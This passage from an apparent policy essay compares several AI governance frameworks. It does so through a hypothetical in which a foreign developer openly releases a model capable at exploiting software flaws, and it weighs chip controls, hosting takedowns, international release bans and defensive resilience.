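Imagine that a company outside the United States publishes the weights of a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The best closed models reached the same level six months earlier. American officials have no authority over the developer, and thousands of people download the model on the first day. The frameworks point to different steps:

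| Framework | Now | Before the next such model |
|---|---|---|
| Buchanan's triad | Little that would affect this model | Restrict the developer's access to chips |
| Kembery's triad | Look for large fine-tuning jobs on rented compute, and restrict data that would make the model more dangerous | Press developers to test first and release in stages |
| Map of harms and actors | Identify who is within reach, such as cloud hosts and suppliers of hospital software | Give duties to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply |
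| Company regulation | Ask large American developers what their similar models can do | Require them to report new dangerous capabilities promptly |
| Nonproliferation plan | Keep advanced chips from hostile groups | Negotiate a ban on releasing weights above an agreed danger level |
| Adaptation buffer | Finish defenses that should have begun at least six months earlier | Forecast sooner and seek short delays |
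| Resilience | Help defenders use the model to find and fix their own flaws | Keep strengthening defenses, and avoid a ban |

Their advice for the first weeks is largely compatible, because officials can ask cloud companies to watch for suspicious computing jobs while hospitals repair their software. Özcan and colleagues recommend pairing open models with investment in public readiness. Of the two, an American official still controls only the investment in readiness.

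The sharpest immediate dispute would be over American users. An official concerned mainly with proliferation might want domestic hosting sites to remove the model. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that a hospital's security team would lose easy access to a useful tool, while a criminal could download it from a foreign site. They have the better argument for this model, because its weights are already public.

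The frameworks differ more about the next release. Hendrycks and colleagues would try to persuade the other government that neither country gains if terrorists get such models. China's draft controls on hacking tools suggest its officials share some of this concern. If the talks fail, a US-only ban would stop American companies from publishing similar models but leave foreign ones available. American defenders who need to run models on their own machines would then depend on foreign developers for the best ones.

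The case for a ban would be stronger if the model's dangerous skill were virology instead of hacking, because a vaccine takes much longer to produce than a software fix. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would also help, wherever the model came from, but only if suppliers in other countries did it too. Both policies would therefore need international cooperation, so the difficulty of getting it isn't by itself a reason to prefer resilience.
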